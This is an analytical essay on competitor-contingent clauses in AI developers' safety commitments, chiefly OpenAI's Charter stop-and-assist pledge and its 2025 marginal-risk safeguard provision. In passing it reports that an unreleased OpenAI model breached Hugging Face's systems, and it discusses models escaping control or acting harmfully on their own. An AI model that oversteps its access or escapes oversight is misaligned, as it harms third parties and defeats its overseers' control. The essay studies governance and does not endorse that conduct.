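# Competitor-contingent clauses in frontier AI developers' safety commitments

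## What these clauses are and where they appear

A competitor-contingent clause is a provision in a frontier AI developer's safety commitments that makes the developer's obligations depend on what other developers do. Frontier developers are the small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these clauses let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Others require it to match rivals that are more careful. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI went further and promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with another project and help it.

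Apart from the Charter pledge, the clauses mostly sit inside longer policies, usually called safety frameworks.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Most frameworks cover a few severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, lists the usual ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattack, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the AI.

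The main component of a safety framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also crosses the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

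This threshold became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, its first model to do so. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold here set conditions on how OpenAI could go ahead. Meeting those conditions required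 some delay and a good deal of security work, both of which a rival with no such policy would avoid.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It drew on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, the model-testing group now called METR, and loosely based its "AI safety levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to pause whenever it could build stronger models but could not make them safe. OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023, with a framework that graded models from low to critical and ruled out deploying any that still scored above medium with safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI also encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar policies. Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, with thresholds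 it calls Critical Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. That promise contains no exception for what rivals do. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and its approach may "evolve" as long as it gives its reasons publicly.

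By December 2025, about ten months after the French summit, twelve companies had frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included only ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories; the other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development, but all twelve had provisions for their own revision.

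Most of these commitments are voluntary policies that the developer can rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a "voluntary framework", is the ninth version in under three years. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The company need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect. The web page for Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed the Astra results and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of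 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

California and the European Union now impose some legal duties on developers. OpenAI covers those duties in a separate document and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Even so, a company that finds a commitment too burdensome can usually amend it instead of invoking an exception. If nobody has invoked a given clause, that is therefore weak evidence that the original commitment held.

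### Baseline, marginal and absolute risk

Arguments for letting a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do nearly always rely on a distinction between kinds of risk.

Suppose a rival has released a model with no safeguards, creating a 4% chance of a mass-casualty attack in the coming year. For a second developer that has not yet released anything, that 4% is the baseline risk, because it exists whatever the second developer does. Suppose also that the second developer's model would create a 3% chance of such an attack if it were the only model in the world. That 3% is its absolute risk. But most people who would misuse it can already misuse the rival's model, so releasing it raises the total only from 4% to 4.5%. The extra half a percentage point is its marginal risk.

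So the same model poses an absolute risk of 3% and a marginal risk of half a percentage point. This is a serious problem for a developer that has promised to keep absolute risk low, but one that looks only at marginal risk may decide that expensive safeguards would reduce risk very little.

But every other developer can make the same calculation. If eight developers in turn each add half a percentage point, the risk doubles from 4% to 8%, even though no single release seemed to add much. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern and traces it to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline compares a new model with a world that lacks modern AI systems. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as those models become more dangerous. OpenAI uses a pre-AI comparison for its "High" biological weapons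 threshold, which is based on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. In its first policy, Anthropic expressly excluded other companies' language models from the baseline because it feared a "race to the bottom".

Comparisons with an existing level of risk are normal in other industries. European transport regulation, for instance, has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But using a competitor's failings as the yardstick is odd. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

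They also point out that the overlap in the example does not hold for every danger. Attackers can choose between models, so one unguarded model may partly substitute for another, but this substitution does not apply to loss of control over an AI system. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model's marginal risk is therefore 0.99 percentage points, almost all of its 1% absolute risk.

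### The collective action problem

Total risk depends on several developers, and none of them controls it. In the example, the second developer could remove its own contribution entirely and the world would still face the 4%. Meanwhile, it would lose money and time, and some of its customers would move to the rival. Anthropic argues that safety would also suffer if careful developers paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Each developer can reason this way, so all of them may continue even if every one would prefer that all held back.

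Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, while acknowledging that the situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think the problem is real, but that a company which believes in it ought to press harder for regulation than Anthropic has, since rules that bind everyone are the obvious remedy. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have spurred others to act, a benefit the example leaves out. The example's 4% figure assumes that nobody responds to the pause, but the main dispute is over how much one developer's restraint changes what its rivals and governments do.

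### Three kinds of clause

A relaxing clause permits weaker safeguards when a rival acts less safely. It follows from reasoning about marginal risk. Once someone else has released a dangerous capability, the developer may decide that its own precautions no longer reduce risk enough to justify keeping them. Such a clause does not have to remove all safeguards, and it may come with conditions.

A matching clause requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards, or to delay, when its competitors are safe enough or far enough behind. The rationale is that a developer loses little by adopting strong protections if every competitor has them, and can wait without much risk of being overtaken if no competitor is close.

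Under both relaxing and matching clauses, the developer is strict if others are strict, but the clauses differ in what the developer does when it doesn't know how its rivals are behaving. Under a relaxing clause it keeps its strong safeguards until it has evidence that a rival is lax, whereas under a matching clause it can carry on without the stronger safeguards until it has evidence that a rival is careful or that it is itself in the lead. This difference matters because good evidence about competitors is scarce. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep their safeguards confidential and find even their own models hard to assess. Anthropic, which has moved from relaxing to matching clauses, expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its matching clauses apply.

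OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge concerns who builds the technology, while the other clauses concern how carefully each developer builds it. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do.

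Such clauses, or hints of them, are common. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 (METR's twelve companies plus Shanghai AI Lab) and found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The references range from a detailed procedure at OpenAI to a passing mention of "existing tools" at Amazon, so the count is a better measure of how widespread the reasoning is than of how many companies have a usable clause.

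### Six questions to ask of a clause

Clauses with similar wording can commit a company to very different things. Six questions help to tell them apart.

1. What triggers it? A rival's finished release is fairly easy to observe. A rival's being "on track" to build something is much harder to establish, and a clause that turns on it could come into force before any danger exists.
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred? Usually it is the developer itself, which has a commercial interest in the answer. A board or an outside reviewer may have to agree.
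3. What then changes? The developer may have to act, or may merely gain permission to. The change might cover a single risk, such as cyberattack, or the whole policy.
4. What floor remains? The floor is the level below which safeguards may not fall even after the company has used the clause. If the floor is "somewhat better than the rival", it drops whenever the rival gets worse. A fixed list of protections does not.
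5. What must the developer disclose? Competitors, governments and the public can respond to a change only if they hear about it, and they can check the reasoning only if they also see the evidence.
6. Is the change later reversed? The rival might withdraw its model or fix it. Without a duty to restore the old safeguards, or at least a date for reviewing the decision, a temporary exception can become the normal standard.

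## OpenAI's Charter pledge to stop competing and assist another project

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research lab with no commercial products. Under the heading of long-term safety, it wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race that left too little time for precautions. OpenAI therefore pledged that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

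The pledge makes sense given OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this, so it had a reason ordinary companies lack to help a competitor succeed.

### The wording

The trigger depends partly on how close the rival is to building AGI, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could disagree about whether this covers physical labour, or jobs that an AI does well only under supervision. Judging how close a rival has come is harder. OpenAI had to promise to act before the rival built AGI, because help would come too late afterwards, so someone has to estimate the rival's chance of success over the next two years. With little information about the rival's unreleased models and research, two well-informed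 people could easily give estimates of 30% and 70%.

The phrase "before we do" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still some way off, or that the rival looks likely to finish first, even if only by a few weeks. On the first reading, the pledge applies only once OpenAI has clearly fallen behind. The second reading covers a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest and OpenAI would find it hardest to stop. OpenAI offered the better-than-even figure only as an example, so it is not a firm threshold on either reading.

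The trigger also requires the rival project to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, but OpenAI defined neither term. "Value-aligned" could mean only that a project aims for AGI to benefit everyone, or it could also require agreement with OpenAI about how to share the benefits and who should control the technology. "Safety-conscious" could mean having a published safety framework, or being willing to delay a profitable release by a year, which is much harder to establish in advance. It is also unclear whether a government programme could qualify, or a careful company whose government might seize its work. Under a loose test, OpenAI could have several projects to assist at once, while a very strict test would exclude every project.

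OpenAI did not specify who applies the test, so by default it judges its rivals' values itself. I doubt any other gap in the wording matters as much.

Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the heads of AI companies distrust one another and that each believes he is the one who would handle AI safely. If so, OpenAI's leaders could sincerely reject every candidate project.

The Charter is nearly as unclear about what OpenAI would then have to do. "Stop competing" might mean ending the training of frontier models, or also withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. "Assisting" might mean lending safety researchers, or handing over computing power and model weights. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the key terms are undefined and that the rival would presumably have to consent. OpenAI did not say whether it would still stop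 if the rival refused its help. It could also ask for a say in the rival's safety decisions, fail to get it, and keep competing because there was no agreement.

The Charter sets no minimum standard for the project OpenAI assists once that project can use OpenAI's staff and computers. Unusually, the risk lies with the project receiving help, since the pledge does not let OpenAI weaken its own safeguards.

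The pledge also does not require OpenAI to publish its assessments of rivals, or even to make any, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has assessed a rival and found the trigger unmet or has never assessed one. The pledge has no provision for reversing course if the assisted project becomes careless or changes owners. By then OpenAI might have lost the teams it would need to start again.

### From 2018 to the merger approach of 2023

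OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the pledge as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The others were a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit parent that could override for-profit interests. The essay summarised the pledge as a clause about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing them late in AGI development, and gave no further detail on what would trigger it.

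The pledge had some legal backing at the time. The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors therefore had notice that managers might honour the pledge at investors' expense. Someone would still have had to decide that the pledge's triggering condition had been met.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board did propose merging with a rival, though during a leadership crisis. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to press reports over the following days, the directors then approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, and Altman returned within a week.

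The board's offer to merge with Anthropic is weak evidence about the pledge either way. A merger would have resembled what the Charter describes, because it would have ended the competition between two leading developers. But the offer followed a dispute over Altman's candour, and it does not show that the board thought Anthropic was within two years of AGI.

The episode is more informative about the practical obstacles. Amodei could refuse, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman. A future board that ordered the company to stop competing would face the same difficulty, because much of the help it could offer a rival would come from employees, who are free to go elsewhere.

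### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. This put the pledge in doubt. According to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the plan, the stop-and-assist commitment was part of the old structure, would by default have been absent from the first proposal, and was kept in the final one.

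The Charter survived OpenAI's restructuring through terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in October 2025 in return for not opposing the restructuring. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) required the new corporation to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the corporation "will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's condition is more direct, since OpenAI committed the corporation to "using the principles" in the Charter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

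These terms give the pledge more legal weight than a statement on a website would have, but they don't require OpenAI to carry it out. The California memorandum lists decisions that need the nonprofit's written approval, and others that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Editing the OpenAI Charter, even to delete the pledge, is on neither list. (Both lists do cover certain changes to the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which is also called a charter.) However, if OpenAI honoured the pledge by merging with a rival or selling it major assets, the nonprofit would have to approve, and a change of control would require notice to the attorney general.

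OpenAI may not be free to delete the pledge. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a particular web address. A court could read that as the text posted there in October 2025, in which case removing the pledge might be a breach, or as whatever OpenAI posts there. The only parties to the memorandum are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would not be one. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general has a broader role under that state's law, representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

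Another term, which may matter more, requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If stopping to assist a rival is a safety issue, the directors could not refuse merely because it would cost investors money. The Charter lists the pledge under "Long-term safety", which supports treating it as a safety issue. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it takes "safety and security" to cover, and a board could call the decision to leave a market a commercial one.

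### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles that omits the pledge. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The resilience principle comes closest to the pledge. Under it, Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further.

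Under the newer kind of cooperation, OpenAI would work with others for a while and then proceed with its own work, whereas under the Charter it would give up its own attempt in favour of somebody else's. The newer kind does not require a rival to be ahead, or OpenAI to approve of the rival's values. It is easier to imagine OpenAI cooperating in this way, but a leading rival would have much less assurance that OpenAI would stay out of the race.

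Some news coverage treated the new principles as a replacement for the Charter. Desmarais's Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two documents and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the pledge intact, contrary to other reports that OpenAI had deleted it.

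The pledge's current standing inside OpenAI is unclear. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but the April post did not mention the Charter. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. Yet under the commitment to Delaware, the corporation uses the Charter's principles to pursue its mission. Both sets can formally apply at once, but OpenAI has given little indication of which it would follow if a rival pulled ahead. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission whether it remains committed to the pledge, and to describe any preparations to carry it out.

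### Has a rival met the trigger?

By late 2026 some prominent forecasts of AGI fell within the Charter's two-year window. In November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In October, according to press reports, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expected AGI within two to three years. These better-than-even odds, together with the safety frameworks that several developers have published, could be taken to mean that the trigger has occurred.

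These forecasts are about the whole field, but the pledge concerns a particular project. Suppose three developers each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66% (close to Legg's estimate), even though no single developer has anything near a better-than-even chance.

In practice the developers' chances are correlated because they use similar methods and hardware. If one succeeds, the others probably will too, and several might each have a 55% chance. All of them, very likely including OpenAI, would then meet the two-year threshold. But the pledge applies when another project comes close before OpenAI does. If everyone is equally close, it is doubtful that any rival meets that condition, and OpenAI gave no rule for choosing which one to assist.

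According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Anyone who believes that will not think a rival is about to build AGI first. Altman has an interest in believing it, and the Charter lets the company he runs judge whether a rival is close.

The forecasts may concern different events. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a lower bar than the Charter's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work, while Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A developer could reach one of these well before another.

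So the forecasts do not show that the trigger has occurred. A convincing case would need evidence about a particular rival, for example that it had an unreleased system that already did most office work with little supervision while OpenAI's best model was a year behind. It would also need evidence of the rival's values, such as a record of accepting costly delays for safety. OpenAI has never announced invoking the pledge, but it has disclosed so little that outsiders cannot rule out that a rival has come close enough to warrant a serious review.

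### The pledge as a remedy for racing

The pledge has gaps, but it addresses a real problem, and in one respect it does so better than a pause. A developer that pauses alone lets careless developers take the lead. Under the Charter, OpenAI would hand its resources to another careful developer, which would reduce competition between careful developers while keeping OpenAI's staff and computers working on their side.

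Suppose a careful rival could finish an AGI system in twelve months, or in eighteen with thorough testing, and OpenAI would finish in fourteen. If OpenAI keeps competing, a rival that tests thoroughly will finish four months after OpenAI. If OpenAI stops competing and helps, the rival can take the full eighteen months, and OpenAI's researchers might shorten the testing or find faults that the rival's staff missed.

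The pledge could have benefits long before that point. A developer that wanted OpenAI out of the race would have a reason to be careful and to let outsiders verify that it was. Cooperation might also reduce hostility. Felstead argues that working together gives each developer a stake in the others' safety, and cites theoretical work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which enmity between teams racing to build AI can increase the danger of disaster. Unlike an agreement to slow down, the pledge does not depend on every developer making the same promise at the same time.

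The benefit of OpenAI's withdrawal depends on who else is competing. If a third developer in the example would finish in fifteen months, the withdrawal moves the rival's deadline back by only one month. In 2018 it was easier to imagine a race between two or three laboratories. With more competitors, one company's exit gives the leader less extra time, unless the company's help speeds up the leader enough to open a wide gap. Speeding up the leader is also a risk if OpenAI has misjudged the leader's values.

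### Why the pledge may not bind

The strongest argument that the pledge cannot bind is that OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making it in 2018 but would give up the most by honoring it, when AGI was near and a share of the market for it was worth an enormous amount. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, put the nonprofit's stake in the restructured company at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, with employees and other investors owning the rest. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion, which implies a company worth about $750 billion. That stake is also the nonprofit's endowment, so the body meant to put the mission first would lose much of its wealth if OpenAI stopped competing and the share price collapsed.

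The restructuring removed the cap on returns, which OpenAI had cited alongside the pledge in 2023. OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters is meant to protect their decisions from financial pressure. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the California agreement, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board.

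Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how independent the nonprofit is in practice, although it was not about the pledge. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, said that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and had met no pushback. This is evidence that the committee can delay a release, but that is a far smaller step than ceasing to compete. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and indicated that it had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. If its directors had to judge whether a rival was close to AGI and safe enough to assist, they would probably have to rely on the company's own researchers.

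OpenAI's board could also cite serious reasons of principle for refusing to stop. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and combining two of the leading developers might do that. It also wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. Its April 2026 principles give still more prominence to resisting concentrated power, and in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent such concentration.

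Finally, antitrust law exists to prevent deals in which one competitor agrees to stop competing with another, and Felstead warns that carrying out the pledge could raise problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI over a looser form of cooperation, an alleged agreement to slow AI down. A company could cite the legal risk as a reason not to carry out the pledge, and even a company that sincerely wanted to would need its lawyers to find a lawful way.

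OpenAI could make the pledge much more credible before a rival gets close to building AGI. It could publish the criteria for deciding when the pledge takes effect, choose an outside panel to apply them, and outline an assistance agreement for lawyers and regulators to examine. These steps would not force a future board to stop competing, but they would make it much harder for the board to hide a refusal to honor the pledge.

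## OpenAI's 2025 provision for adjusting safeguards

Unlike the Charter pledge, which concerns a careful rival that is ahead, section 4.3 ("Marginal risk") of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025, concerns a careless one. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its own safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. This relaxing clause runs to one paragraph and three bullet points, and OpenAI listed it among the main changes from the previous version of the framework.

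OpenAI briefly justified the provision with the marginal-risk argument that a rival's unguarded system could raise the risk of severe harm in the world, and so "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". In the framework's change log, OpenAI also presented the provision as a way to reinforce responsible practices across the industry. This is less obvious, since permission to loosen one's own safeguards does not make other developers more careful. Any such effect must come from the conditions OpenAI attached.

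### High and Critical capability

The provision applies to capabilities that OpenAI grades as High or Critical in one of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
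|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
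| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

These grades describe what a model could do before OpenAI adds protections such as refusals and monitoring, so OpenAI may still deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards required for each grade but does not change the grades.

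### The trigger

OpenAI can use the provision only if another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three areas, and has done so without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must also be able to "rigorously confirm" all this.

The words "develop or release" are broader than they need to be. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the same day, mentioned only a rival that releases a high-risk system, and said OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed. The framework, which is the actual policy, requires OpenAI to confirm only that the rival has built or released the system without comparable safeguards, which "could" increase the baseline risk. An unreleased model in a rival's data centre carries some risk, because somebody may steal it or it may act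 harmfully on its own. But it gives ordinary criminals nothing, so it is a poor reason to make OpenAI's own public products easier to misuse, and the announcement's version is more sensible.

It is also hard to judge whether two developers' safeguards are comparable. OpenAI lists several ways to protect against malicious users: training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to people it has reason to trust. Suppose a rival's model refuses fewer dangerous requests than OpenAI's, but the rival sells it only to 200 vetted laboratories. OpenAI could fairly call the rival's safeguards weaker, stronger or comparable, depending on which attackers it had in mind.

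OpenAI set no standard of evidence for confirmation. It could test a rival's public product and count how often the model helps with a dangerous request, but it could not see how many people review the rival's alerts or how well the rival protects its weights. The trigger is easiest to establish against developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because OpenAI can run and retrain those models itself. These developers are also the least able to add safeguards after release.

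### The conditions for an adjustment

Once OpenAI has confirmed the trigger, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in the affected area, but it has no duty to do so. If a rival recklessly releases a biology model, for example, that does not permit OpenAI to loosen its protections against cyberattack.

To adjust its safeguards, OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate this.

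The overall-risk condition is the most important, but OpenAI did not define "meaningfully". In the earlier example, a rival's unguarded model creates a 4% chance of a mass-casualty attack in the coming year. If OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.5 with reduced ones, reducing them would raise the total risk by 0.4 points. That is about a tenth of the baseline and might look small, but it would also mean 20 more expected deaths that year if the attack would kill 5,000 people. OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and it could judge this increase meaningful or not without misusing the word.

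The acknowledgement has to be public, so OpenAI would have to tell customers, governments and its own staff that it had lowered its protections. But the framework does not require it to name the rival, describe the old and new safeguards, or publish the evidence that the trigger occurred. It also does not specify when the acknowledgement must be made. In the April announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would "first" confirm the change in the risk landscape and acknowledge the adjustment, which suggests advance notice, but the framework would also allow an acknowledgement in a footnote to a system card (the safety document published with a model) on the day of release.

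OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, so the minimum it must meet falls if the rival's safeguards weaken. If OpenAI's model refused 90% of seriously dangerous requests and the rival's refused 30%, this condition would let OpenAI drop to 35%. If the rival's refused only 10%, OpenAI could drop to 15%. If the rival published its weights and people removed the refusals, almost any safeguard would count as more protective, and only the overall-risk condition would limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards.

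If the rival is nearly as careful as OpenAI, the relative floor is the main constraint, because it leaves OpenAI little room to reduce its safeguards. Each condition therefore partly makes up for the other's weakness. The protection is weakest when the rival has almost no safeguards, because it then depends entirely on OpenAI's own estimate of a small difference in the probability of a rare event.

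OpenAI committed to share information about its claim to be more protective, but did not say whether the information would go to the public, to a government or only to other developers. It would also have no duty to restore its own safeguards if the rival fixed its model, though it promised a general review of the framework at least once a year.

### The baseline factor in section 4.2

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting any of these conditions, under Section 4.2, which covers the ordinary decision on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The Safety Advisory Group, the panel of OpenAI leaders that makes this judgement, considers how capable the model is, the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this baseline by reviewing other developers' models that have crossed the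 thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

Suppose the group would normally want OpenAI's safeguards to stop 95% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon, but the safeguards on a new model stop only 80%. A rival has already released an equally capable model whose safeguards stop almost none. Under section 4.3, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 80%, but it would have to rigorously confirm the facts and announce the adjustment. Under section 4.2, the group could instead find 80% sufficient for this release because would-be attackers already have the rival's model, and OpenAI could release the same product without announcing an adjustment.

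This works because OpenAI never quantified "sufficiently minimize". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related criticism that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, which leaves the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance. If OpenAI had published a requirement of 95%, a release at 80% would have been an exception. Without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell an exception from an ordinary judgement.

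On a more charitable reading, section 4.3 governs every case in which a rival's conduct leads to weaker safeguards, and section 4.2 only covers what information the group should collect. But OpenAI does not say this, and it asks only for "public evidence" of a rival's safeguards in section 4.2, while it requires rigorous confirmation in section 4.3. It also does not say whether a high baseline should make the group more cautious or more lenient. A group worried about the total risk could respond to a dangerous rival model with more caution, for example because attackers might combine the two models. But OpenAI says that a high baseline limits what its own safeguards can achieve, which more naturally supports leniency.

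The framework does contain a general duty of disclosure, under which OpenAI promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any other decisive context. If a rival's model was decisive, the disclosure should include that. But OpenAI may summarise or redact these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property, and a factor can influence a decision without being decisive. Employees may also request a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive material, so it would be somewhat harder to conceal a rival's influence from OpenAI's own staff.

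### Who decides

Nobody outside OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has met the trigger. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without the group. The group may seek independent expert opinion but does not have to.

The main check is the board, which can reverse decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. But the directors would usually depend on OpenAI's staff for information about a rival's model, and a mistaken judgement would be hard to spot. An executive who wants to release a product soon also has an incentive to judge a competitor's safeguards inadequate.

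The same people can also amend the framework. The group reviews proposed amendments, and its recommendation goes through the same decision process. An amendment does not depend on a competitor's actions or require a finding about overall risk.

### Reactions in April 2025

The provision drew immediate criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

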